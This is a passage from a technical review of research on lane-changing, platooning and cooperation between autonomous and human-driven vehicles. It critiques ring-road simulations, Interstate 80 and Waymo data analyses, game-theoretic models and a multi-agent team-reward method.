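For some combinations of HV and AV density, then, the two classes do not both gain in the simulation. Large gains were unlikely at 25 vehicles per mile of lane, because most vehicles already drive close to their top speed. The losses at other densities matter more. Separate speeds for each class, with margins of error from the ten runs, would show which of these losses are real.

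Heavy congestion remains untested. The densest scenario has 70 vehicles per mile of lane, about 30 per cent of the roughly 230 at which traffic would stand still, assuming vehicles 5 metres long and 2 metres apart. The motorway recordings in Chen and colleagues' other study count against their reason for leaving out heavier traffic. The recordings are mostly of congested traffic, yet they include periods when both cars and trucks were faster than full mixing would allow.

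The experiment also can't show whether the extra 90 to 130 vehicles an hour would keep traffic moving at rush hour, because the number of vehicles on the closed ring never changes. On a real motorway, a higher maximum flow is valuable mainly because it can delay the start of a queue when more vehicles arrive than the road can carry.

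## How the vehicles sort themselves and how the sorting is measured

Chen and colleagues explain the gains on the ring road by the way the vehicles arrange themselves. Their hypothesis is a chain of four steps:

1. The lane-change penalty makes AVs change lanes less often, so other vehicles find it easier to change.
2. The speed term in the reward draws AVs into platoons and into the lanes they prefer.
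3. HVs find those lanes occupied and change lanes more often in search of better positions.
4. The HVs' new positions alter the AVs' decisions, and the cycle repeats.

If each round reinforces the last, the two classes end up in different parts of the road and both are better off. Otherwise the traffic stays mixed. The hypothesis does not specify what determines the outcome, except that both classes' decisions matter.

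### Fewer lane changes by AVs, more by HVs

To check the first and third steps, Chen and colleagues counted the lane changes per vehicle after the loading period of each test run. AVs changed lanes less often than in the baseline run, and HVs did so more often. The researchers describe both differences as significant.

The drop in lane changes among AVs fits the first step, but the penalty may not be the only cause. In the baseline run, AVs have to return to the right after overtaking, so passing one slow vehicle can take two lane changes. If the researchers switched off the built-in rules, trained AVs can stay on the left and would change lanes less often even without a penalty.

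The road gains space only if all vehicles together spend less time changing lanes, because the loss grows with that total under Jin's rule. At a penetration rate of 25 per cent there are three HVs for every AV, so one extra lane change per HV cancels three fewer per AV. Jin also considers the loss negligible in sparse traffic, where a vehicle can find a gap without making anyone brake. The first step should therefore matter most in dense traffic with many AVs.

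### One run from 100 to 1,200 seconds

The evidence for lane preferences and platoons comes from screenshots of a run with 40 vehicles per mile of lane and 75 per cent AVs, or about 56 AVs and 19 HVs.

| Time (s) | AVs | HVs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Spread over all three lanes, no large platoons | Spread over all three lanes |
| 451 | Moving into the middle and left lanes, a few small platoons | More of them in the right lane |
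| 600 | Same lanes, larger platoons | Still trying different lanes |
| 1,200 | Left lane, and platoons in the middle lane | Right lane, and part of the middle lane |

This traffic was in equilibrium at 451 seconds by Chen and colleagues' criterion, but the platoons kept growing after that. The speed averages start at 451 seconds, so they include traffic that was still sorting itself and may understate the final gain.

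The sorting is also slow. At 18 metres per second, a vehicle covers about 20 kilometres between the first screenshot and the last. On a real motorway many vehicles would have left by then, and AVs in the left lane would have to cross the other lanes to reach an exit. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* describes the same drawback for AV-only lanes on the side away from the ramps.

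At this penetration rate the two classes could in theory have separated completely, with the HVs in one lane and the AVs in the other two. The HVs that stayed in the middle lane probably did so because it was faster. If all 19 HVs had the right lane to themselves, they would travel at about 18.7 metres per second and the AVs at about 20.9, based on the simulator's car-following model and the same average top speeds and standstill distance as before. Many HVs could then gain speed by moving left, and would do so under their lane-changing rules.

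### What makes the two classes choose different lanes

The second step is the hardest to explain, because a congested lane moves at one speed for everyone in it. Suppose two congested lanes hold the same number of vehicles in random order, and AVs make up 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. The ring-road headways give means of 1.26 and 1.36 seconds, so the lane with more AVs moves about 8 per cent faster. The higher speed attracts HVs as much as AVs, and HVs that move in slow the lane down again.

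An AV itself gains little from following another AV rather than an HV. It can follow a quarter of a second closer, which at 15 metres per second is a one-time gain of 3.75 metres. The two classes probably respond differently for other reasons, most likely the AVs' higher top speeds and the HVs' requirement to keep right.

SUMO's default settings strengthen the effect of top speed by forbidding overtaking on the right, so a fast vehicle has to move left to pass.

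Erdmann notes that the keep-right rule is geared towards German motorway traffic. In *Something special about lane 0?* (2022), a thread on the sumo-user mailing list, the developer writes that the rule "definitely introduces a bias in lane usage" and that setting one parameter to zero removes it. HVs on the ring gather in the lane the rule sends them to, but Chen and colleagues interpret this as a response to the AVs.

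Rerunning the simulations without the rule, and without the simulator's other differences between left and right, would help show whether the rule causes the sorting. If it does, the vehicle classes should stay mixed. If AVs only need lanes of their own, they should settle on the left in some runs and on the right in others.

An even easier test needs no new training. The network's input includes the class of each nearby vehicle, so the researchers could present the same situation twice, changing only the class label of the vehicle ahead in the next lane. If the estimated value of moving there hardly changed, the AVs would not be seeking each other out, and the platoons would be a by-product of fast vehicles gathering in fast lanes.

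### Counting platoons

Chen and colleagues measure the sorting with a score they call the spatial organization metric. It combines a number for platoons with a number for how far apart the two classes are. The first is the platoon benefit:

platoon benefit = (AVs in platoons − number of platoons) / all AVs

Subtracting the number of platoons excludes each platoon's leader, on the simplifying assumption that only followers benefit. If 24 of 30 AVs travel in six platoons, the benefit is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6.

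*Analysis of the impact of heterogeneous platoon for mixed traffic flow* (2024) describes an earlier measure called platoon intensity, the share of AVs that are in any platoon, including leaders. In the same example, that share is 0.8. The two measures differ most when platoons are short. For example, 30 AVs in 15 pairs have a platoon intensity of 1 but a platoon benefit of 0.5.

The platoon benefit matches the theory better because it equals the share of AVs that closely follow another AV. With the ring-road headways, each of these followers has a headway a quarter of a second shorter than it would behind an HV, so the 18 followers in the example save 4.5 seconds of headway in total.

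The benefit keeps rising as platoons merge, even though longer platoons are not always better. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* reports earlier research in which platoons raised a road's capacity up to a critical size and lowered it beyond that.

The definition of a platoon is also strict. An AV counts as a member if its spacing to the AV ahead is at most one second of travel plus one metre, which is 16 metres at 15 metres per second. Under the simulator's car-following model, an AV with an average top speed keeps a steady gap of about 17 metres at that speed, even with a standstill distance of one metre. At 24 metres per second it keeps 54 metres, more than twice the limit of 25. Applied literally, the limit would exclude AVs that follow one another steadily, especially in light traffic. Chen and colleagues mention no tolerance for this limit.

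### Measuring the distance between the classes

The second number is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The researchers divide each of the three lanes into ten cells of 100 metres, which makes 30 cells. If pᵢ is the share of all AVs that are in cell i, and qᵢ the share of all HVs, the distance is

H = √( ½ × sum over all cells of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The distance is 0 if AVs and HVs are spread over the cells in the same way and 1 if no cell contains both. Because the cells divide the road lengthwise as well as by lane, the distance can also reflect groups of AVs and HVs that alternate along a single lane.

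An example with whole lanes as cells is easier to follow:

| Lane | Share of AVs | Share of HVs | (√p − √q)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.210 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.007 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.153 |

The last column adds up to 0.370. Half of that is 0.185, and its square root is 0.43. Nearly all of the distance comes from the outer lanes, where the shares differ most.

The metric gives the platoon benefit a weight of 0.5 and the distance a weight of 1:

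score = 0.5 × platoon benefit + H

The combined score for the two examples is 0.3 + 0.43 = 0.73, out of a possible 1.5. Distance counts double even though it is less closely connected to road space, and Chen and colleagues give no reason for the weights. One can't tell from a rise in the score alone whether AVs formed platoons or merely moved to another lane. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring platoon rate, lane changes, average speed, collisions and road capacity separately.

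### How much sorting chance produces

With 30 cells and few vehicles, the distance is well above zero even if the vehicles don't sort themselves. Twelve AVs can occupy at most 12 cells, so at least 18 contain none, and some of those are bound to contain HVs. D'Haultfœuille, Girard and Rathelot describe the same bias in measures of segregation between neighbourhoods, firms or classrooms. When each unit contains few people, these measures indicate segregation even if people were allocated at random.

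The next table gives the approximate distance in three of the ring-road scenarios. The third column assumes that every vehicle is equally likely to be in any cell. The fourth assumes that the classes divide between the lanes as in the example above, but that vehicles are positioned randomly within each lane. Real vehicles keep apart, so the exact values on the ring will differ.

| Scenario | AVs and HVs | Distance by chance | Distance with sorted lanes |
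|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per mile of lane, 25% AVs | 12 and 35 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 25 per mile of lane, 50% AVs | 23 and 23 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 70 per mile of lane, 50% AVs | 65 and 65 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

A distance of 0.7 could therefore mean strong sorting in dense traffic or no sorting in light traffic. Platoons also form by chance. When the two classes are equally common and randomly ordered, half of the AVs follow another AV. Chen and colleagues sensibly report only the difference between the scores with trained AVs and in the baseline run. Both runs have the same numbers of vehicles and cells, so chance adds about the same amount to each score.

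Even after the subtraction, scenarios aren't comparable. The same division of lanes raises the distance by about 0.1 in light traffic and by more than 0.2 in dense traffic, because the distance starts higher in light traffic and has less room to rise.

A better estimator can only partly fix this. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016) prove in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* that even the best estimator of the squared distance is reliable only if both groups are large compared with the number of cells divided by its natural logarithm. For 30 cells that ratio is about nine, so the 12 AVs in the sparsest scenario are too few. Using three whole lanes as cells would help more, since chance would then account for less than 0.2 even in that scenario.

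### Where sorting increased

With trained AVs, the score was generally above the baseline and rose over time, except in the scenario with 25 vehicles per mile of lane and 25 per cent AVs. Chen and colleagues attribute this exception to ample road space, which lets self-interested vehicles drive fast without any organisation.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because scores did rise in the scenarios with 50 and 75 per cent AVs at the same density, which have equally few vehicles on the road. The number of AVs must matter as well. Twelve AVs on three kilometres of lane rarely meet, and with so few of them the score starts high and fluctuates a lot, so a small amount of sorting would be hard to see.

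### Does sorting follow the predicted surplus?

Chen and colleagues then compare the rise in the score with the cooperation surplus that the bargaining model predicts at the same densities. The correlation is 0.53, so differences in one account for about 28 per cent of the variation in the other. On the fitted line, each 0.1 rise in the score goes with a surplus about 0.23 percentage points larger. They take this as support for both the model and the simulation, and suggest that better spatial organisation is a viable way to achieve collective rationality on real roads.

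The model computes the predicted surplus from the densities of the two classes, so the surplus does not measure anything the vehicles did. The fitted line gives a surplus of 3.18 per cent even where sorting did not increase.

Density may drive both the surplus and the score. Chen and colleagues note that low values of both come mainly from light traffic and high values from dense traffic. With equal numbers of AVs and HVs, and the car-following assumptions given earlier, their benchmark formula gives a surplus of about 3.3 per cent at 25 vehicles per mile of lane and 5.1 per cent at 70. The same division of lanes also has twice the effect on the Hellinger distance at 70 as at 25. Both the surplus and the score would therefore rise with density even if the vehicles sorted themselves equally well at every density.

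Part of the increase in the surplus comes from the constant scaling parameter, which exaggerates the saving in dense traffic. With the quarter-second headway entered directly, the surplus rises only from about 2.6 to 3.2 per cent.

The reported p-value of zero doesn't rule out a common cause. It also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the points come from only 12 combinations of density and penetration rate. Comparing scenarios with the same density would be more informative, and so would using the measured change in each class's speed instead of the predicted surplus.

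### Sorted traffic in which one class loses

The Hellinger distance is 1 whenever AVs and HVs are completely separated, however the road is divided, so it doesn't measure whether the division is fair. Suppose AVs make up 10 per cent of congested traffic and have one of three lanes to themselves. With the ring-road headways, the HVs need 92 per cent of the road to keep the speed of fully mixed traffic. They get two thirds and drive 27 per cent slower, while the AVs have far more room than they need. If AVs make up half the traffic, the same division leaves them worse off, as in the earlier example of a reserved lane. According to *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, reserved lanes likewise tend to be worthwhile only as AVs become more common.

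Drivers can also sort themselves into a worse arrangement without any rule that confines them. *Charging While Driving Lanes* (2025) simulates a motorway on which the right lane charges electric vehicles as they drive. Electric trucks gather in that lane and travel more slowly. As their share of the traffic grows, the differences in speed between lanes widen, throughput falls, and the disruption spreads to the other lanes. More trucks would slow traffic in any arrangement, so the simulation shows self-chosen lanes and falling throughput occurring together but doesn't isolate the effect of sorting.

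The score rose in 11 of the 12 ring-road scenarios, but some AVs were up to 4 per cent slower than in the baseline run. Unless all of those losses occurred in the one scenario where the score did not rise, some AVs lost speed even though traffic had become more organised.

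## Signs of cooperation in recorded traffic

On the ring road, researchers chose the headways, the reward and the human drivers' rules. They don't set these in recorded traffic, so signs of cooperation there would be harder to dismiss as products of the set-up. Researchers have looked for such signs by comparing the average speeds of two classes of vehicle with the speed they would have in fully mixed traffic, and by examining single lane changes to see whether the two drivers gave way to each other.

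These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same manoeuvre. A car driver who brakes hard to let a truck in cooperates with the truck driver but lowers the average speed of cars. A driver who cuts in sharply behind a vehicle of the same class is rude to one person but may free road space for everyone.

### Cars and trucks on Interstate 80

The study of recorded traffic by Chen and colleagues has no AVs in it. Its two classes are cars and trucks, all with human drivers, on a stretch of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. The data cover 45 minutes of the afternoon rush and come from NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle paths. The method has six steps:

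1. Fit a curve of speed against density for each pairing of car and truck, then express the two mixed pairings as scaled versions of the car-behind-car and truck-behind-truck curves.
2. Take a snapshot of the road every half second and work out the density and average speed of each class.
3. Use the curves and densities to calculate the common speed of fully mixed traffic, the minimum road shares and the cooperation surplus.
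4. Compare the recorded speeds with the common speed. The traffic counts as separated if neither class is slower and at least one is faster, and as mixed if both speeds match it. Anything else counts as no efficient equilibrium.
5. Record cooperation if the traffic is separated in this sense and the surplus is positive.
6. For the cooperative snapshots, find the surplus split factor that best reproduces the recorded speeds.

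The researchers used only lanes 2 to 4 of the six, where drivers presumably change lanes mainly to gain speed, as the bargaining model assumes. Lane 1 is reserved for vehicles with several occupants, and lanes 5 and 6 carry entering and leaving traffic and the large trucks that California law keeps to the right.

The curves are based on 1,907 pairs of vehicles in which one followed the other for at least 60 seconds. They exclude the first and last ten seconds of each pair's recording and any moments of acceleration or braking above 1 metre per second squared.

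| Pairing | Pairs | Share of the records |
|---|---|---|
| Car behind car | 1,830 | 97.2% |
| Car behind truck | 35 | 2.2% |
| Truck behind car | 39 | 0.4% |
| Truck behind truck | 3 | 0.1% |

The scaling parameter for a car behind a truck is 0.4528, so at a given speed a car takes up 2.2 times as much road behind a truck as behind another car. For a truck behind a car the parameter is 2.5996, so the truck takes up 38 per cent of the road it would need behind another truck. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because truck drivers sit higher and can see further ahead over a car. However, the reference curve for trucks is based on only three pairs.

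The calculated surplus was positive throughout, and the traffic met the test for cooperation in 13.83 per cent of instances. The surplus averaged 0.15 in those instances and 0.11 in mixed equilibrium. The researchers infer from this difference that a larger surplus makes cooperation more likely. They also estimate a gain of 330 vehicles an hour in each lane, which is 15 per cent of a capacity of 2,200.

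### Can the published figures yield a surplus of 15 per cent?

They apparently can't. With these scaling parameters, the surplus formula becomes

surplus = 1.21 × (truck share of traffic) × (minimum road share of cars) − 0.62 × (car share of traffic) × (minimum road share of trucks)

The first term is the road saved because cars no longer follow trucks, and the second is the road lost because trucks now have to follow trucks. The saving is small because trucks were only 1.85 per cent of the vehicles in the middle lanes and 2.7 per cent of those left after filtering. The next table gives the highest surplus the formula allows, assuming trucks need no road at all, and the surplus from the fitted curves when mixed traffic moves at 20 mph.

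| Truck share | Highest possible surplus | Surplus with the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.85% | 2.2% | −0.6% |
| 2.7% | 3.2% | −0.9% |
| 15% | 15.3% | −3.7% |

Separating cars from trucks would save road space only if a truck behind a truck took up less than 1.96 times as much space as a car behind a car. On the fitted curves, the ratio is at least 2.2 at every speed, so the bargaining model would predict full mixing.

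The three truck pairs make the last column uncertain, but the highest possible surplus doesn't depend on them. For the surplus to reach 15 per cent with 2.7 per cent trucks, cars would have to take up seven and a half times as much road behind a truck as behind a car.

An error in the common speed could explain the discrepancy. At 80 vehicles per mile of lane and 1.85 per cent trucks, the published parameters give a common speed of about 19 mph. If the calculation had returned 15 mph instead, the surplus would be 0.15. Both classes would also exceed the common speed more often, which would inflate the count of cooperative moments. This explanation is a guess, because Chen and colleagues don't report how far the two classes exceeded the common speed.

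The estimate of 330 extra vehicles depends on the same value of 0.15. It also assumes that the traffic actually gained the surplus as road space, although the researchers calculate the surplus from densities and following distances. In the theory, mixing is efficient only when there is no surplus to share, but the researchers count mixed traffic with an average surplus of 0.11 as efficient.

### How often would chance look like cooperation?

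Cooperation in 13.83 per cent of snapshots is not evidence of anything beyond ordinary fluctuation. If cars and trucks didn't cooperate at all, and their average speeds fluctuated independently around the common speed, both would be above it in about a quarter of the snapshots. If the same braking waves slowed both classes, their speeds would rise and fall together and the share would be even higher.

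A useful placebo test would be to pick 39 cars at random, treat them as the second class and repeat the comparison of speeds. If these cars "cooperated" with the rest as often as the trucks did, differences between the classes would not explain the result.

There would also be only two or three trucks on the road at any one time, since three lanes of the 544-metre section hold about 110 vehicles at the average spacing of 14.8 metres. The average truck speed in each snapshot is therefore the speed of two or three drivers. At 20 mph a truck takes about a minute to pass through, so it appears in about 120 consecutive snapshots, and the thousands of snapshots in the recording cover only a few dozen independent trucks.

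### Who gained on the motorway

The best-fitting surplus split factor is 0.8067, which gives cars 81 per cent of the surplus and trucks 19 per cent. But the filtered data contain 1,401 cars and 39 trucks, so each truck gets 8.6 times as much as each car. Chen and colleagues count a truck as 1.5 cars to allow for its size, and on that basis trucks receive 4.8 times their proportional share and cars 0.84 times theirs. The researchers suggest that trucks' size and weight let them take up road space more aggressively, and that their longer headways may also contribute.

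The researchers estimated the split ten times on different parts of the data and got nearly the same answer each time, which they take as a sign that the model may transfer to other roads. But snapshots half a second apart are almost identical, so unless the researchers divided the data by time, each part would contain much the same traffic.

The fit worsens faster when cars get more than 81 per cent of the surplus than when they get less. Chen and colleagues interpret this as tolerance among car drivers, who each lose little if their class gives up some of it. Simple arithmetic may also explain it. With a surplus of 0.15, raising the split factor by 0.1 moves 1.5 per cent of the road from trucks to cars. Trucks lose about a third of the road they need, so their predicted speed drops sharply, while the cars' speed hardly changes.

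### Two conflicts with the ring road

On Interstate 80, the surplus was larger and cooperation was more common in lighter traffic. From the ring-road experiment, however, Chen and colleagues conclude that collective rationality tends to be more evident at higher densities.

The motorway study attributes the decline to the difficulty of changing lanes in dense traffic. This difficulty could make cooperation rarer, but it can't shrink the surplus, because the study's formula for the surplus doesn't account for lane changes.

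The conflict may be smaller than it looks because the Interstate 80 traffic was denser. Its average spacing corresponds to about 109 vehicles per mile of lane, compared with a maximum of 70 on the ring road. The surplus could grow as density first increases, then shrink as traffic approaches a jam, where vehicles occupy most of the road's length.

The lane-change results from the motorway and the ring road are harder to reconcile. On the motorway, vehicles changed lanes most often during cooperation and least often outside equilibrium. Chen and colleagues suggest that active lane-changing helps vehicles use the width of the road. But their explanation of the ring-road gains starts with AVs changing lanes less, although HVs there changed lanes more.

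Traffic density could explain the motorway pattern without any cooperation. Drivers have more room to change lanes in lighter traffic, and the separated state was also more common in lighter traffic. Comparing periods of equal density would test this, but the researchers counted lane changes minute by minute, so 45 minutes of traffic give only about 45 separate counts.

### Two drivers at a lane change

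Chung and colleagues looked for cooperation between a vehicle changing lanes and the vehicle it moves in front of. Of the 7,636 Waymo lane changes they studied, 533 had an AV moving in front of an HV and 1,706 had an HV moving in front of an AV. The other 5,397 involved only HVs, so the data included no lane changes between two AVs.

The researchers used k-means clustering, which divides cases into groups so that each case is as close as possible to its group's average. They applied it separately to ten measurements of the vehicle changing lanes and four of the vehicle behind, setting the number of groups to two each time. They then named the groups cooperative and defective.

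| Measurement | Cooperative | Defective |
|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes: time taken | 4.6 s | 3.6 s |
| Changing lanes: angle to the lane | 4.1° | 6.3° |
| Changing lanes: speed gained | −0.2 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| Vehicle behind: speed gained | −5.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Vehicle behind: hardest braking | 3.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² |

Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the names are open to interpretation. A driver who slows by 5 metres per second in a city may be making room for someone or stopping at a red light.

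By this measure, AVs were more cooperative than HVs in both roles. When changing lanes, 69.0 per cent of AVs cooperated, compared with 57.9 per cent of HVs. When another vehicle cut in ahead of them, the figures were 33.1 and 26.1 per cent.

Part of the AVs' higher cooperation rate could come from the situations they were in. HVs cooperated in 25.5 per cent of cases when another HV cut in, but in 32.5 per cent when an AV did, which is almost the AVs' own rate. People may be more accommodating around Waymo's cars, or those cars may drive on streets where everyone brakes more often.

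### Estimating what each driver stood to gain

To find out whether an encounter was a dilemma, the researchers needed payoffs, which nobody can observe directly. They inferred them from the drivers' choices, assuming that a driver usually, but not always, picks the better option:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + exp(−r × (C − D)))

C and D are the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting, given how likely the other driver is to cooperate. The number r measures how consistently a driver chooses the better option. For an HV changing lanes in front of another HV, r was 1.23, so if cooperating were worth 0.5 more than defecting, the driver would cooperate 65 per cent of the time. With the AVs' r of 1.82, the figure would be 71 per cent. If both drivers choose in this way and each correctly anticipates the other's probabilities, they are in a quantal response equilibrium.

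The payoff of each outcome is a weighted sum of 11 measurements taken just before the lane change, including gaps, relative speeds and accelerations. Chung and colleagues set the payoff of mutual defection to zero and estimated 216 weights and six values of r. The model predicted the total number of cooperators well, but individual encounters only moderately well. It identified 27 per cent of the cases in which the vehicle changing lanes defected and the one behind cooperated.

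These payoffs are the values that make the drivers' choices look most reasonable. They aren't speeds and may reflect safety, comfort or habit, so a cooperative outcome with a high payoff doesn't show that either vehicle saved time.

### Which encounters were dilemmas

A driver's payoff is R if both drivers cooperate, P if both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The encounter is a social dilemma for that driver if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and the driver has a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear of being exploited (P > S), or both.

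The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear, while the Stag Hunt involves only fear. Chicken involves only greed. In it, each driver wants to push while the other yields, but the worst outcome is for both to push.

| Game | Vehicle changing lanes | Vehicle behind |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85 | 381 |
| Stag Hunt | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | 4 | 54 |
| All dilemmas | 269 (3.5%) | 848 (11.1%) |

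Both drivers faced a dilemma in only 33 encounters, all between two HVs. In most of the other encounters with a dilemma, one driver was tempted or afraid while the other had no such conflict. The textbook games, in which both players face the same choice, therefore describe most lane changes poorly.

The vehicle behind faced a dilemma more often when an AV was involved. This happened in 15 per cent of cases when an HV cut in ahead of an AV and 17 per cent when an AV cut in ahead of an HV, compared with 9 per cent between two HVs. AVs may cooperate more often than people, but these dilemmas still occur when AVs are involved.

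### Repeated encounters

Chung and colleagues then simulated how behaviour might change over time. They placed 400 vehicles on a grid, and each vehicle either always cooperated or always defected. At every step the vehicles played one of the recorded situations with their neighbours, in both roles. A vehicle then compared its average payoff with that of a random neighbour of its own class, and was more likely to copy the neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had done better.

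At the start, 51 per cent of autonomous vehicles (AVs) and 42 per cent of human-driven vehicles (HVs) cooperated. Cooperation generally grew over 200 steps, whether AVs made up 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the vehicles. When each vehicle interacted with all others up to three cells away, all 20 runs ended in full cooperation. But with 20 per cent AVs and no reshuffling of the grid, cooperation among the AVs stayed about level.

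The result depends on conditions that motorways rarely provide. Drivers usually meet strangers once and can't see how well others' habits serve them. The simulation also gives each vehicle the same strategy whether it is changing lanes or another vehicle is cutting in, whereas real drivers cooperated about twice as often when changing lanes. And because the data have no encounters between AVs, the researchers assumed that an AV's payoffs are the same whether it meets an AV or an HV, so the simulation isn't evidence of whether AVs cooperate with one another.

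### Missing aggression in the data

Chung and colleagues offer a method more than a finding, because a team with some of the same members had already questioned the Waymo recordings. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the recordings with their own helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix from January 2023. The Waymo data contained too few short headways and too little hard braking.

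The recordings date from before 2021 and come in 20-second clips. Waymo's software smooths each path using data from before and after each moment, which can hide abrupt movements. Thirteen lane changes by the taxis in Phoenix differed more from 200 in the Waymo data than those 200 differed from one another. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues can't separate the effects of smoothing from those of newer software or a different city.

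The Waymo study also includes only completed lane changes, so it omits encounters in which the driver behind refused to yield and the other driver gave up. Because smoothing also hides hard braking, the data probably underrepresent the encounters in which drivers' interests conflict most, and dilemmas may be more common than 4 and 11 per cent.

### When lane-changing hurts everyone

Simulations had suggested a larger role for dilemmas. In *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues simulated two kinds of driver on a two-lane loop. Cooperators always kept to their lane, and defectors changed lanes to get ahead. The payoff was average speed. The researchers varied the mix of drivers at several traffic densities, given here as fractions of the density of a full road.

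| Density | Faster for the individual | Best for traffic as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No difference | No difference |
| 0.14 | Changing lanes | Everyone changes lanes |
| 0.16 | Changing lanes | Everyone keeps to a lane |
| 0.18 | Changing lanes | Everyone changes lanes |
| 0.19 | Changing lanes | More than half keep to a lane |
| 0.21 | Changing lanes | Everyone keeps to a lane |
| 0.24 | Changing lanes | Fewer than half keep to a lane |
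| 0.60 | Changing lanes | Everyone changes lanes |

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears only at moderate densities and is most severe at a density of 0.21. Traffic at moderate densities can flow fast if nobody disturbs it, but frequent lane changes cause it to collapse into a jam. Once a jam exists, a driver who fills an empty space helps everyone.

Later models add other kinds of conflict. In *Complex traffic flow that allows lane-changing and hampering intrinsically contains social-dilemma structures*, Iwamura and Tanimoto let the driver behind help or obstruct the lane change. They found either a Chicken game or a Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on traffic density. Chicken was rare in the Waymo data. In *Dangerous drivers foster social dilemma structures hidden behind a traffic flow*, Tanimoto, Fujiki and colleagues modeled defectors as drivers who break lane-changing and speed rules.

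The low percentages in the Waymo study don't contradict these simulations, because Chung and colleagues count only the payoffs of two drivers, while in the simulations the harm spreads through the traffic. An encounter without conflict between two drivers can still be part of a dilemma for everyone behind them. In the Japanese recordings described earlier, a lane change slowed more than five following vehicles on average.

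The simulations are also relevant to the lane-change penalty in the ring-road experiment. If about 230 vehicles fill a mile of lane, the ring road's 40 and 55 vehicles per mile correspond to densities of about 0.17 and 0.24. At densities close to these, Tanimoto and colleagues found that traffic moved best when all or more than half of the drivers changed lanes, but the severe dilemma at 0.21 lies between the two. The two simulators differ too much for an exact match, but a penalty that speeds up traffic at one density could plausibly slow it down at another.

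## Whether pursuing one's own speed is enough

In the simulations by Tanimoto and colleagues, drivers who cared only about their own speed kept changing lanes at densities where everyone would have gone faster by staying in their lanes. Many researchers therefore give AVs another goal, such as forming platoons, making room for merging traffic or reducing everyone's delay. They usually test whether traffic improves. Two other questions matter just as much: who is worse off as a result, and whether AVs that learn to pursue their own speed would have done as well on the same road.

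### Rewarding AVs as a team

In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, Mu, Zhang and Park argue that AVs pursuing speed break up platoons. An AV may leave its platoon to follow a faster HV, giving up the shorter headway it can keep behind another AV. In their simulation, an AV keeps 1.5 seconds behind an HV and 1.0 second behind another AV. This 0.5-second difference is twice the one in the ring-road experiment.

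Their remedy is one reward that all AVs share. It is a weighted sum of six terms, nearly all of them averages over the AVs:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Speed, as a fraction of the desired speed | 0.2 |
| Being in a platoon | 0.3 |
| Having stayed in a platoon for at least three seconds | 1.0 |
| Penalty for changing lanes, half as large again for leaving a platoon | 0.5 |
| Penalty for closing in on the vehicle ahead | 1.0 |
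| Penalty for each collision | 5.0 |

Before averaging, an AV contributes 0.2 to the team's reward when it drives at full speed and 1.3 when it is in a lasting platoon. The team would therefore receive more reward if its AVs stayed in a platoon, even driving very slowly, than if they drove fast separately.

When all AVs get the same reward, it is hard to tell whose action earned it. Mu and colleagues handle this with QMIX, a method for training teams. Each AV has its own estimates of the value of moving left, moving right and staying in lane. During training, a second network combines the AVs' estimates into one value for the whole team, and each correction applies to that total. The second network can give an AV more or less weight depending on the traffic, but never a negative weight, so raising one AV's estimate never lowers the total. On the road, each AV can then take the action with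 its own highest estimate, and together these actions have the highest value for the team, so no central computer has to choose for them. Adding up the estimates instead worked almost as well in the end, but training took longer.

The researchers tested the method with 24 vehicles on a three-lane road, in 100 runs of 80 seconds at each penetration rate. They compared it with two fixed rules. The speed-seeking rule is the MOBIL model with a low politeness factor. The platoon-seeking rule allows a lane change only if it meets MOBIL's criteria and brings the AV closer to another AV. The next table gives the share of AVs in platoons. The second column is a calculation of how many AVs would have another AV directly ahead or behind if the 24 vehicles were in random order.

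| Penetration rate | Random order | Speed-seeking rule | Platoon-seeking rule | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 15% | 10% | 28% | 35% |
| 37.5% | 53% | 52% | 69% | 81% |
| 50% | 67% | 70% | 79% | 89% |

The headline result, 25 per cent more platooning than the best cooperative rule, comes from the first row, where only three AVs are on the road. The advantage is 13 per cent when AVs make up 50 per cent of vehicles. A more useful comparison, between the second and third columns, shows that AVs that seek speed end up in platoons about as often as they would by chance.

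More platooning brings vehicles closer together. Mu and colleagues use the spacing in the runs with 50 per cent AVs to calculate a capacity of 1,909 vehicles an hour per lane with the team reward, 1,884 with the platoon-seeking rule and 1,809 with the speed-seeking rule. The platoon-seeking rule, which is simple and needs no training, therefore achieves three quarters of the team reward's gain over the speed-seeking rule. At 12.5 per cent AVs, the three capacities differ by at most 17 vehicles an hour per lane.

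The team reward seems to reduce average speed only slightly. With 50 per cent AVs, the average was 19.4 metres per second with the team reward and 19.5 with the speed-seeking rule. But these averages cover all vehicles, so AVs could have lost speed while HVs gained it, or the reverse. They therefore don't show whether the team reward is a Pareto improvement.

Defenders of self-interest can object that the comparison includes no self-interested learners. MOBIL uses only the immediate acceleration from a lane change, whereas the ring-road AVs learned from what happened later. At the same penetration rate, Chen and colleagues reported a gain of 130 vehicles an hour per lane over their simulator's built-in rules, compared with the gain of 100 over MOBIL here. The two studies measure capacity differently, so these figures don't show that selfish learners do better, but they give no reason to think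 they do worse.

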